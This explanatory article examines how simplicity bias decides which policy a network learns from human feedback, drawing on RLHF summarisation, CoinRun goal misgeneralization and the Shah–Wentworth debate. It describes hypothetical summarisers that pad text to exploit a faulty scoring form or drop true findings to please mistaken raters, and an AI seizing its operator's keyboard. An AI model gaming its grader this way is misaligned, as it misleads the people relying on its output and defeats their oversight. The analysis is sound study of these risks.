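# Simplicity bias and which policy a neural network learns from human feedback

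## Why the training data alone does not fix what a network learns

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn a simple solution when many solutions fit its training data equally well. This matters for AI safety because developers shape language models partly through human feedback, which never covers every case a model will later face. Several policies, or rules for turning an input into an answer or action, can therefore score the same in training and behave differently afterwards. For example, a model could learn to do what people want or to predict what they would approve of, and these two policies differ wherever people are wrong.

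### How a language model gets its training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts from mostly arbitrary values. A computer then changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the training data. Developers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but nobody writes the policy, which is whatever the adjusted parameters compute. A network's generalization is how it behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

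A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting model continues text and does little else when asked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with only pretraining, which received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

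Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained network. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply good answers and the network learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, a grader scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a test suite or another model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines these pieces, and a model that learns to summarise reports for human raters will serve as the example from here on. OpenAI built a close relative in 2020 for posts on the forum Reddit, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe. Raters read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one; the published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the raters' choices.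 It gives each summary y of a post x a number r(x, y). When the rater preferred y₁ to y₀, its loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores much higher and large when the order is wrong. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the summariser to raise r, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

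Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. But the raters saw very few of the summaries the model wrote during training, because the reward model scored them instead. An earlier version of the project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used at most 60,000 human labels for two million scored outputs.

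After a network's initial training, developers now use human feedback as one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

### Counting the policies that fit

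Suppose a network must answer 20 yes/no questions about a report, and people have labelled 12 of them. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to answer all 20, of which 2⁸ = 256 match the labels perfectly and so have the lowest possible loss. For each of the eight unlabelled questions, the answer is yes in 128 of these 256 patterns and no in the other 128. A thirteenth label would cut the 256 to 128, but the remaining patterns would still be evenly split on each of the other seven questions.

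If the twelve labels alternate yes, no, yes, no, most people would continue the alternation through question 20, although all 256 possible continuations fit the labels equally well. The preference for alternation comes from the person reading the list. A learning method also needs a preference, because it ends up with one pattern and the labels don't determine which. Whatever determines the choice is called inductive bias. It can come from the layout of the network, the random starting values, the way the updates work, or earlier training. A simplicity bias would favour alternation if the measure of simplicity counts alternation as simple. The next section compares several such measures.

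With real inputs the number is far larger than 256, since nobody can list all the reports a summariser might receive. Machine-learning researchers call the problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, which are examples that developers set aside for testing. This is the usual test of a model, and it cannot distinguish such predictors. D'Amour and colleagues found predictors that did equally well on it but behaved very differently in use, in fields from medical imaging to language processing.

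Preference data also leave open what a reward model learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models on the same set of summary comparisons, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 models predicted held-out human choices with nearly the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. However, reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen summary well below the score from the model that picked it, which suggests that each model makes errors the others don't share. The disagreement persisted from 220 million to 3 billion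 parameters, though both sizes are small by present standards.

### Four summarisers with the same marks

Back to the summariser. Let a report contain, in an appendix, the finding that a treatment fails in older patients. Four policies might be at work in the model:

- The intended policy does what people want, and when someone asks, it reports what the model itself believes.
- The judgement-predicting policy picks the summary it predicts a person would judge best.
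- The label-predicting policy picks the summary it predicts will get the best recorded score, including any faults in how scores are recorded.
- A bundle of rules of thumb has no single aim. It might open with the conclusion, keep whatever sounds like a result and stay brief.

In the first situation, the rater has read everything and wants the summary to include the finding. In the second, the rater has skimmed, missed the appendix, and thinks the finding was made up. In the third, the rater has read everything, but a fault in the scoring form records full marks for any summary over 100 words.

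| Policy | The rater is right | The rater is mistaken | The form has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Short and accurate, with the finding | Includes the finding and loses marks | Short and accurate, with the finding |
| Judgement-predicting | Short and accurate, with the finding | Leaves the finding out | Short and accurate, with the finding |
| Label-predicting | Short and accurate, with the finding | Leaves the finding out | Pads the summary past 100 words |
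| Rules of thumb | Short and accurate, with the finding | Keeps or drops the finding depending on its wording | Collects the extra marks only if a rule happens to make the summary long |

All four policies agree only when the rater is right and the form works. If the training set contained only such cases, all four would have the same loss and the feedback could not distinguish between them. Any mistaken ratings in the set give the intended policy a somewhat higher loss. A later section discusses whether this difference is large enough to matter.

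Mistaken ratings are common. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Training on human ratings can also reward copying. A summariser trained by Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. The researchers suspected that raters were checking mainly for copying, because that is quick. They also offered another explanation, that copied sentences are usually true. In their own check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate. The copying alone does not show whether the model learned a judgement-predicting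 policy or a bundle of rules that includes "copy whole sentences", because both would copy under these raters.

In the same project, a model was being trained to continue stories cheerfully when a bug flipped the signs of the reward and the penalty for drifting while the team slept. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce explicit text whatever the prompt. Its behavior matched the faulty score rather than the raters' preferences, but that does not make it a label-predicting model in the sense of the table. The updates strengthened whatever the faulty signal rewarded, so the model did not need to predict scores to learn this behavior.

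### The agent that ran to the right

The best-known real case of a network learning the wrong policy while earning full reward in training comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Collecting the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, but "get the coin" and "go right" coincided in every training level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally went past the coin without collecting it.

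In reinforcement learning, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but scores badly because it acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise, the failure counts as incompetence. The model doesn't need to have desires or represent a goal internally. In one of the paper's examples, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was given a prompt with ten worked arithmetic problems. Each had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

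The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a retrained CoinRun agent reached the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% managed by a script of random rightward moves and jumps. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked at the internal state of such an agent and found signs that it does not represent the coin.

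Even within one agent, two components learned different stand-ins for the goal, although both trained on the same levels with the same coin. Langosco and colleagues' training method uses an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, whereas the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall.

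It is hard to say in general which goal a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected a network to learn a stand-in for the real goal when the stand-in is easier to learn, for instance because it uses simpler features. But which features are simpler depends on the details. In one of their mazes, an agent that had learned to fetch a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on 108 maze agents and found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. They also found that what an agent learned to pursue in a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal, and that swapping the stages could change the outcome considerably.

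A piece of mathematics suggests why the starting point matters so much. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ, and let reinforcement learning change only the weights. Policies with less than the best training reward fade out. For two policies i and j that both earn the best reward r*, while the mixture as a whole averages R, the ratio of their weights changes according to

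d/dt ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R).

The right-hand side is positive whenever policy i starts out more likely, so its lead grows even though its reward is no higher. In this idealised model, the prior (how strongly a learning method favours each solution before it sees the training data) determines which of the equally rewarded policies training favours.

They also built a small language model that mixes two personas. "Alice" answers questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on tag A alone raised accuracy on that tag from 40% to 63% and lowered it on tag B from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from their tags. The experiment shows that training scores can rise while accuracy collapses on other inputs, though real models do not have such distinct personas.

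In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Another possible remedy is to change the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes methods that aim to keep the worst shortfall in reward small across environments. In simple grid worlds, these methods were more robust than standard training, though not in every case.

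The 2% remedy worked because the researchers could move the coin and the game would still give the correct reward. To separate the intended policy from one that predicts raters' judgements, a summariser's developers need correct labels on the reports that raters misjudge, but the labels come from raters. Experts can correct some of them, but not the ones they also get wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the same obstacle for models that pursue the grader's approval. Such a model behaves exactly like one with the intended aim whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so a wider range of training cases may not expose it. Impossibility theorems, discussed later, set related formal limits. So a summariser with excellent marks could belong in any row of the table.

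## What simplicity bias is and how it is measured

A short rule explains the alternating labels in the previous section, and neural networks tend to learn functions that a short rule can describe. But researchers measure simplicity in several ways, and a policy that is simple by one measure can be complex by another. Predicting that a network will learn "the simplest policy" therefore means little without specifying the measure.

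### Four measures of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so researchers use stand-ins. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how many distinct chunks a compression algorithm stores as it reads a string. Program length also depends on what the programming language already contains. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), which studies the trade-off between description length and the amount of training data, similarly notes that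 prior knowledge in a learning algorithm changes how long a description has to be.

Another approach measures how quickly the output changes when the input changes. Low-frequency functions give similar inputs similar answers. By this measure the alternating labels are as complex as possible, since the answer changes at every step along the list. When the inputs are strings of bits (ones and zeros), researchers can flip one bit at a time and record how often the answer changes. They call this the function's sensitivity.

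Small weights are also a common sign of simplicity. Weights are the parameters that multiply a network's inputs and intermediate results, and their size is usually measured by the sum of their squares. Small weights keep the output from responding steeply to the input, so this measure is related to frequency. However, the sum depends on the parameter setting, and different settings can implement the same function. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the parameters that feed into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it changes the sum of squares but not the function. Scoring a function therefore requires finding the smallest weights that implement it.

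The last measure is a function's share of parameter space, which is the probability that a network with all its parameters drawn at random implements the function. A function with a large share counts as simple. The share depends on the network's architecture and the distribution used to draw the parameters.

Two functions of seven bits show how these measures can disagree. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. Parity returns yes when an odd number of the bits are ones. A very short program computes it, but flipping any bit of any input changes the output, so its sensitivity is 100%. The second function returns yes on 30 inputs chosen at random and no on the rest. There are about 2⁹⁷ ways to choose 30 inputs out of 128, so a program for this function typically needs about 97 bits to specify the list. Yet at most 47% of single-bit flips change its output. Parity is therefore simpler than the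 arbitrary list by program length but more complex by frequency.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) scored many functions of seven bits by several measures, including Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity and the size of the smallest logical expression. The measures correlated, but not perfectly. Entropy, a cruder measure, depends only on the balance of 0s and 1s in a function's outputs, so it rates the regular string 101010… as highly complex. Among functions with maximum entropy, the networks' error on new inputs still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity, so entropy missed something that mattered for learning. Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

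### From parameters to functions

The same paper introduced the parameter–function map, which maps each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with those parameters. Many settings can produce the same function, and the question is how many settings produce each function.

Functions of seven bits are small enough to test this directly. Each function gives a one or a zero for each of 128 possible inputs, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one output, which has about 2,000 parameters. They set all the parameters at random, ran the untrained network on all 128 inputs and recorded the output string. They repeated this up to ten billion times.

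Some strings came up many times in the ten billion draws. If every function had an equal share of parameter space, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7 r), so the most common function appeared in about one draw in 89. If this rule holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the most likely is 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least likely. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude. All the high-probability functions in the sample had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

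A bound from algorithmic information theory predicts this pattern. If P(f) is the probability of drawing function f and K(f) is its approximate Kolmogorov complexity, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound holds because a likely function always has a short description. Anyone who knows the network's layout could in principle work out the probability of every function and give the likely ones short code names. By a standard coding result, a function with probability P then needs a code name of only about log₂(1/P) bits. The layout itself takes few bits to describe, so the layout and the code name together give a short description of any likely function. A function without a short description therefore cannot be likely. The bound is only an upper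 limit on probability, so a simple function can still be rare. It shows what form a bias must take but doesn't prove that a network has one. The evidence for that comes from the sampling experiment.

Suppose a learner draws parameters at random until it finds a network that fits all the training examples. The probability that it learns a particular function that fits is then proportional to that function's share of parameter space. In this idealised case, the share is the function's prior probability, and the training data rule out functions that don't fit without changing the ranking of the rest.

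Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of this bias to find out whether it is what makes networks predict well on new inputs. They used ten layers of 40 units and a different activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. Their function, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and with it, larger initial weights weaken the simplicity bias. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and then predicted the answers for the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better than chance on simple target functions. Those with a standard deviation of 8 did significantly worse than the first group on the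 simpler targets. Both groups did badly on very complex targets.

The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to draw a function from any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this balance at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability instead falls as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 20, and the learner mostly finds complicated functions that happen to fit the data.

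A strong simplicity bias can also favor functions that are too simple. For the three target functions that Mingard and colleagues examined closely, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. If the correct policy is complicated, such a network may learn a simpler policy that matches it only on the training examples.

The team then tested larger networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Errors on new images rose with larger initial weights and with more layers, as expected from the results on seven-bit functions. These networks were too large for a full comparison of prior and outcome.

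### Gradient descent or architecture

The bias described so far comes from the architecture, meaning the layout of the network and its activation function. But developers find parameters by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, rather than by drawing them at random. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small batch of the training examples. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) lists many studies that attribute the simplicity bias to this procedure. For particular losses, it tends to find solutions with small weights, with a wide margin between the classes, or in flat regions where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss.

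If simplicity bias comes mostly from gradient descent, developers could change which policy a model learns from human feedback by changing the training method. If it comes mostly from the architecture, a new training method would have little effect on the policy.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found early evidence that the bias comes from the architecture. They trained the seven-bit network many times on sets of 118 inputs and recorded how often it learned each function. These frequencies were close, with some scatter, to those they estimated for random sampling among parameters that fit the training data. But plain stochastic gradient descent did not reach zero error on this task, so they used two variants of it. The agreement was much worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights in the estimate, and they took some of their results as a hint that gradient descent adds a bias of its own.

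In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis", which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up far more space, so almost any search will find one. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) accept that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data do well on new data, but they attribute this to the way the architecture turns parameters into functions. Bad solutions with a low loss also exist, but random sampling rarely finds them. The result held when they changed the loss function but disappeared when they replaced the network with an architecture they call an "unbiased learner".

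Peleg and Hein (2024) got more mixed results with small training sets in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones that also made no training errors. Making the networks wider improved performance on new data, which they attributed to gradient descent. Making them deeper hurt both trained and random networks, so they attributed that effect to the architecture. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, used a method from molecular dynamics on larger training sets and mostly found that typical networks that fit the training data did about as well as trained ones, or better.

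These studies used different amounts of data, which may explain the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested the range in between. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so a network with about 76,000 weights has a finite but vast number of possible settings. Because random guessing would almost never find a setting that fits 600 images, they ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They used the record of the walk to estimate how many settings have each combination. The longest runs took almost four weeks.

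For their basic network on MNIST, accuracy on new images was as follows:

| Training images | Random sampling | Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Stochastic gradient descent's lead in accuracy over random sampling shrank from 27.4 points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues found a shrinking lead in most of their comparisons, across three networks and two datasets, and concluded that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. But the lead may have shrunk partly because gaps in accuracy tend to narrow as every method approaches 100%, so it helps to compare errors too. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on all images at once with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with stochastic gradient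 descent, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Random sampling was still less accurate in every comparison at 600 images, which is a tiny training set.

A theorem shows that the architecture alone can be enough in some cases. Madhow and Wang considered a learner that picks uniformly among all the parameter settings of a large ReLU network that fit the training data. If the large network has width W and depth D, and a smaller one of width w and depth d closely matches the true function, then the probability of an error on a new input after n training examples is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about ten million parameters. The amount of data needed therefore depends partly on the size of the smallest network that closely matches the true function.

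The proof counts the weight settings that build the small network inside the large one. There are a great many, partly because the weights that feed the unused units can take any value. These settings all compute nearly the same function, which predicts well, and they far outnumber the settings that fit the data but predict badly. The theorem extends to training sets in which an adversary has altered some labels. If the altered fraction is ε and the network's width is W, the guaranteed error rate elsewhere is of the order of Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, the guarantee is therefore useful only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong, and errors in human feedback are much more common than that. The theorem shows that good predictions do not require gradient descent, but because nobody could run such a learner in practice, it leaves open how much gradient descent contributes in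 real training.

The architecture's contribution also depends on details such as the activation function and the size of the starting weights. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias of tanh networks by starting from large weights, but the same change barely affected ReLU networks. A plausible explanation is that large weights give tanh units large inputs, which push them to one of their two extremes. A small change in the network's input can then flip many units, and later layers amplify the effect. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number mainly rescales the output, which leaves a yes/no answer unchanged. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular designs and starting weights. It is strong in the usual ones, and both architecture and gradient descent appear to contribute to it.

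### Singular learning theory and the maze

Random sampling treats every policy that fits the data perfectly as a candidate and discards the rest. In practice a model can also settle on a policy that fits somewhat worse but is simpler. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this trade-off for an idealised learner that spreads probability over the parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule. For a region of parameter space around one solution, the theory defines a free energy F. After n training examples it is approximately

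F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the solution and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The probability of the region is proportional to e^(−F), so the learner favours regions with low free energy.

The coefficient λ describes how many parameter settings near a solution do almost as well as the solution itself. The volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a small amount ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. When λ is small, this volume stays relatively large, and the solution counts as simple. The coefficient is a local analogue of a function's share of parameter space.

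Because n grows faster than log n, the loss eventually outweighs the complexity. Suppose solution A is simpler and solution B is more accurate, so that B's λ is higher by 100 and its average loss is lower by 0.01. Their free energies are equal when n/log n = 100/0.01 = 10,000, which happens at about 117,000 examples. The learner switches from favouring A to favouring B at that point. The change can be abrupt because a solution's probability depends exponentially on its free energy.

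*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, November 2026) extended the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The paper then tested the prediction that training moves in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

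Their test was a maze without inner walls, a 13 × 13 grid whose outer cells form the border. A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for getting there sooner. In the runs they measured most closely, the cheese lay in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The mouse's policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. Training typically passed through three stages:

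- The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese were. The average estimate of λ was 28.
- It headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese if it could do so on the way. The estimate was 126.
- It took a shortest path to the cheese. The estimate was 329.

These are averages over 25 training runs, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. Regret stayed roughly level within each stage, but fell quickly as λ jumped between stages.

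The middle stage resembles CoinRun, except that in CoinRun the wrong policy earned full reward in training. The corner-seeking mouse missed the cheese whenever it lay below or to the right of the mouse, yet this policy lasted through a long period of training. A developer who stopped training then would have had a mouse with the wrong goal, even though the training episodes contained evidence against that goal. More training corrected the goal, but it could not have done so if the cheese had always been in the corner.

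Elliott and colleagues picked these settings because they produced two transitions most often. But when the cheese lay at a random position in 70% of episodes and the reward fell only slightly with each step, the mouse skipped the corner stage and went straight from random up-or-left moves to the best policy. So the mix of training cases affected which wrong policies appeared along the way as well as how long they lasted.

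The maze results fit the formula's qualitative prediction, but the formula describes a Bayesian learner, and nobody has yet proved how such a learner's behaviour relates to that of gradient descent. A method that improves a policy in small steps might also pass through easy partial solutions for reasons largely unrelated to free energy. Late in the final stage, the estimates of λ drifted downwards while the mouse's behaviour barely changed, so the same policy can have more than one complexity score, depending on how the network implements it.

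### No agreed score for a policy that deals with people

Researchers cannot yet use any of these measures to rank the four summarisers of the previous section. They can write down all 128 answers of a seven-bit function and compress them, but they cannot list a summariser's answers to every possible report. They also cannot estimate a summariser's share of parameter space by sampling, because random parameters would almost never produce a working summariser. They can estimate λ for a trained network, but to compare the intended policy with the judgement-predicting policy, they would need two networks, one known to implement each policy.

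Length looks like a simpler criterion for judging a summary than accuracy. Elliott and colleagues expect a reward model to learn that longer answers are better if this predicts the raters' choices about as well as a complex notion of quality would, though they did not test this in the maze study. The intended and judgement-predicting policies are harder to compare because both require understanding the report. A bias that spans 38 orders of magnitude explains why a network doesn't learn one of the countless functions that fit its data but give nonsense on other inputs. We can't use it to predict which of two highly structured policies the network will learn when nobody knows which is simpler or by how much.

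The experiments also start from random parameters, whereas training on human feedback starts from a pretrained model. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Prior knowledge also changes program length. "Write what the rater would like" may be a very short description of a policy for a model that can already predict how people react to a text, but for a network without that knowledge, the description would have to include everything that makes people like a summary.

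## The view that networks will learn to predict what people would think

Predicting what a person would think of an answer may be much easier than predicting everything that happens between that thought and the recorded score. If so, simplicity bias should favour a policy that predicts the person's judgement over one that predicts the score. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who led the 2022 work on goal misgeneralization, made a prediction along these lines around New Year 2020. Shah was debating John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on a mathematical account of abstraction, in the comments under Wentworth's post *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (23 December 2019).

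### The cat on the keyboard

Real agents are part of the world they act on, which LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* page describes as a problem that any theory of rational agents must account for. Much of decision theory instead treats an agent as outside its environment, with fixed channels for information coming in and actions going out. Wentworth pointed out that people are also part of the world, which makes it hard to specify what they want.

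One example is an AI system that infers what its operator wants from keyboard input. Sometimes a cat walks across the keys, and the system treats the keystrokes as an instruction. The developers add a filter against cats, but it also drops some confusing but important messages from the operator. The system might also seize control of the keyboard. Wentworth argued that voice recognition would eventually run into similar trouble, because no channel in the world carries all of a person's output and nothing else. Making the system uncertain about which channel is the right one doesn't help either, since there is no right one.

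For the summariser in the first section, the recorded score corresponds to the keyboard. The label-predicting policy predicts that score, while the judgement-predicting policy predicts the rater's underlying opinion.

Shah reviewed the post in the Alignment Newsletter of 1 January 2020. He agreed that many difficulties in working out what an AI system should optimise come from this source, but he thought a common-sense understanding of human values would be enough, without a formal theory. Wentworth replied that a system that leaves every value judgement to a human still has to identify the human, so the cat remains a problem.

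### Common sense and whether a system uses it

Shah expected developers to build systems with common sense because useful tasks require it, and common sense is enough to handle most of the cases in Wentworth's post. Two problems would remain. The system has to apply its common sense to people's instructions, which Shah thought would probably happen automatically with instructions in ordinary language, as it does with human assistants. The system also must not deceive people. Shah thought common sense is usually enough to recognise deception, so developers could try to detect it in practice even if they can't prove theorems about it.

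Wentworth doubted that machine learning would find the right kind of common sense without a theoretical breakthrough. People have good intuitions about such cases, but nobody knew how to automate them. Shah answered with a prediction task in which someone says "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" and the listener has to guess how many packets are in the bag. A listener who understands exaggeration will guess better, so training for prediction should favour learning to understand it. Toddlers are often too literal and grow out of it, which suggests that people learn this ability too. Shah added that if machine learning could not acquire common sense, it would not lead to transformative AI.

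Language models have since learned to interpret such exaggerations from ordinary training, so Shah was right about that. But Wentworth had meanwhile narrowed the claim, arguing that the parts of common sense that help with almost any task are not enough to connect a system to human values. If the system's objective is whatever is typed on the keyboard, it may be able to tell that the random symbols come from a cat, but it has no reason to prefer the operator's input to the cat's.

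Shah accepted this for a system that maximises an explicit objective, such as the numbers coming from a keyboard. Such a system would have common sense but would not use it to interpret its input. He hoped that training would produce a different kind of system, and thought this might even happen by default. His example was CraftAssist, which follows instructions in the game Minecraft.

### Two policies that fit the same approval scores

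Wentworth then asked whether such training would reward a high approval score, imitation of a person, or something that avoids optimisation altogether. Shah was content with an approval score, but denied that the trained system must therefore maximise the number someone enters at a keyboard. On his account, training imposes constraints of the form "given this instruction, choose the action that people approved of most", and any policy that meets them is a candidate. He thought the most "natural" one might be a policy that "predicts what a real human would think of the chosen action" and picks the action that does best by that prediction.

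A little notation shows where the candidates differ. Let h(x, a) be how good a person would judge action a to be in situation x, and let s(x, a) be the score that ends up on record. Then

s(x, a) = h(x, a) + e(x, a),

where e is the error that the recording process adds. The judgement-predicting policy picks the action with the highest predicted h, and the label-predicting policy picks the one with the highest predicted s. A cat that wanders past at random affects the expected score of every action in the same way, so both policies make the same choice. They can differ when e depends on the action in a way the model can predict, as with the faulty scoring form of the first section.

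Seizing the keyboard is an extreme case. The operator would object, so h is low, but s could be as high as the keyboard allows. If the network never has this option in training, the difference may not show until it first does. If Shah's prediction is right, training won't go wrong in this way, which is one of the more dangerous.

Wentworth replied that it depends on how one measures "natural". If the measure is predictive accuracy, the label-predicting policy does best, because the training data consist of recorded scores. The most accurate policy would involve a detailed simulation of a person at a keyboard. It would inherit every fault in how the data were produced, and would be no better a guide to what people want than what they typed. Nor could it solve a problem that a person couldn't solve by typing.

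Shah agreed about that policy but did not expect a network to learn it, because it is very complex and predicting what the person wants takes much less computation than simulating the room. He offered no way to measure "natural", since he was making an empirical prediction that would be tested by what networks actually learn. He didn't consider this a good solution on paper, because nobody could know in advance that it would work. In practice he would add interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to make the model fail. But as developers trained more powerful systems, they might see evidence that his view was broadly right, and then basic instruction-following could be enough. He did not expect his view to hold at arbitrary scale. Wentworth agreed with all of this, and the exchange ended there.

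The free-energy formula from the previous section, F = nL + λ log n, can express both positions. Simulating the room lowers the average loss L a little and raises the complexity λ a lot. Wentworth's argument describes the limit of a very large number of training examples, n, where the loss decides the outcome. Shah's prediction is about the values of n that developers actually reach. But the formula doesn't account for how model size changes what a network can represent. Shah spoke only of more powerful systems, so he didn't specify whether more data, larger models or more computation would first make his prediction fail.

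### What the cost argument leaves open

A label-predicting policy can be much simpler than a detailed simulation of a room. For example, a network could predict the rater's opinion in the ordinary way and add one rule, that summaries over 100 words get full marks. This is hardly more complex than predicting the opinion alone, and it lowers the loss whenever the faulty form is in use. So Shah's argument counts against the simulated room but not against simple corrections like this one. Whether a network learns them depends on how common and how predictable the errors are, which a later section examines with numbers.

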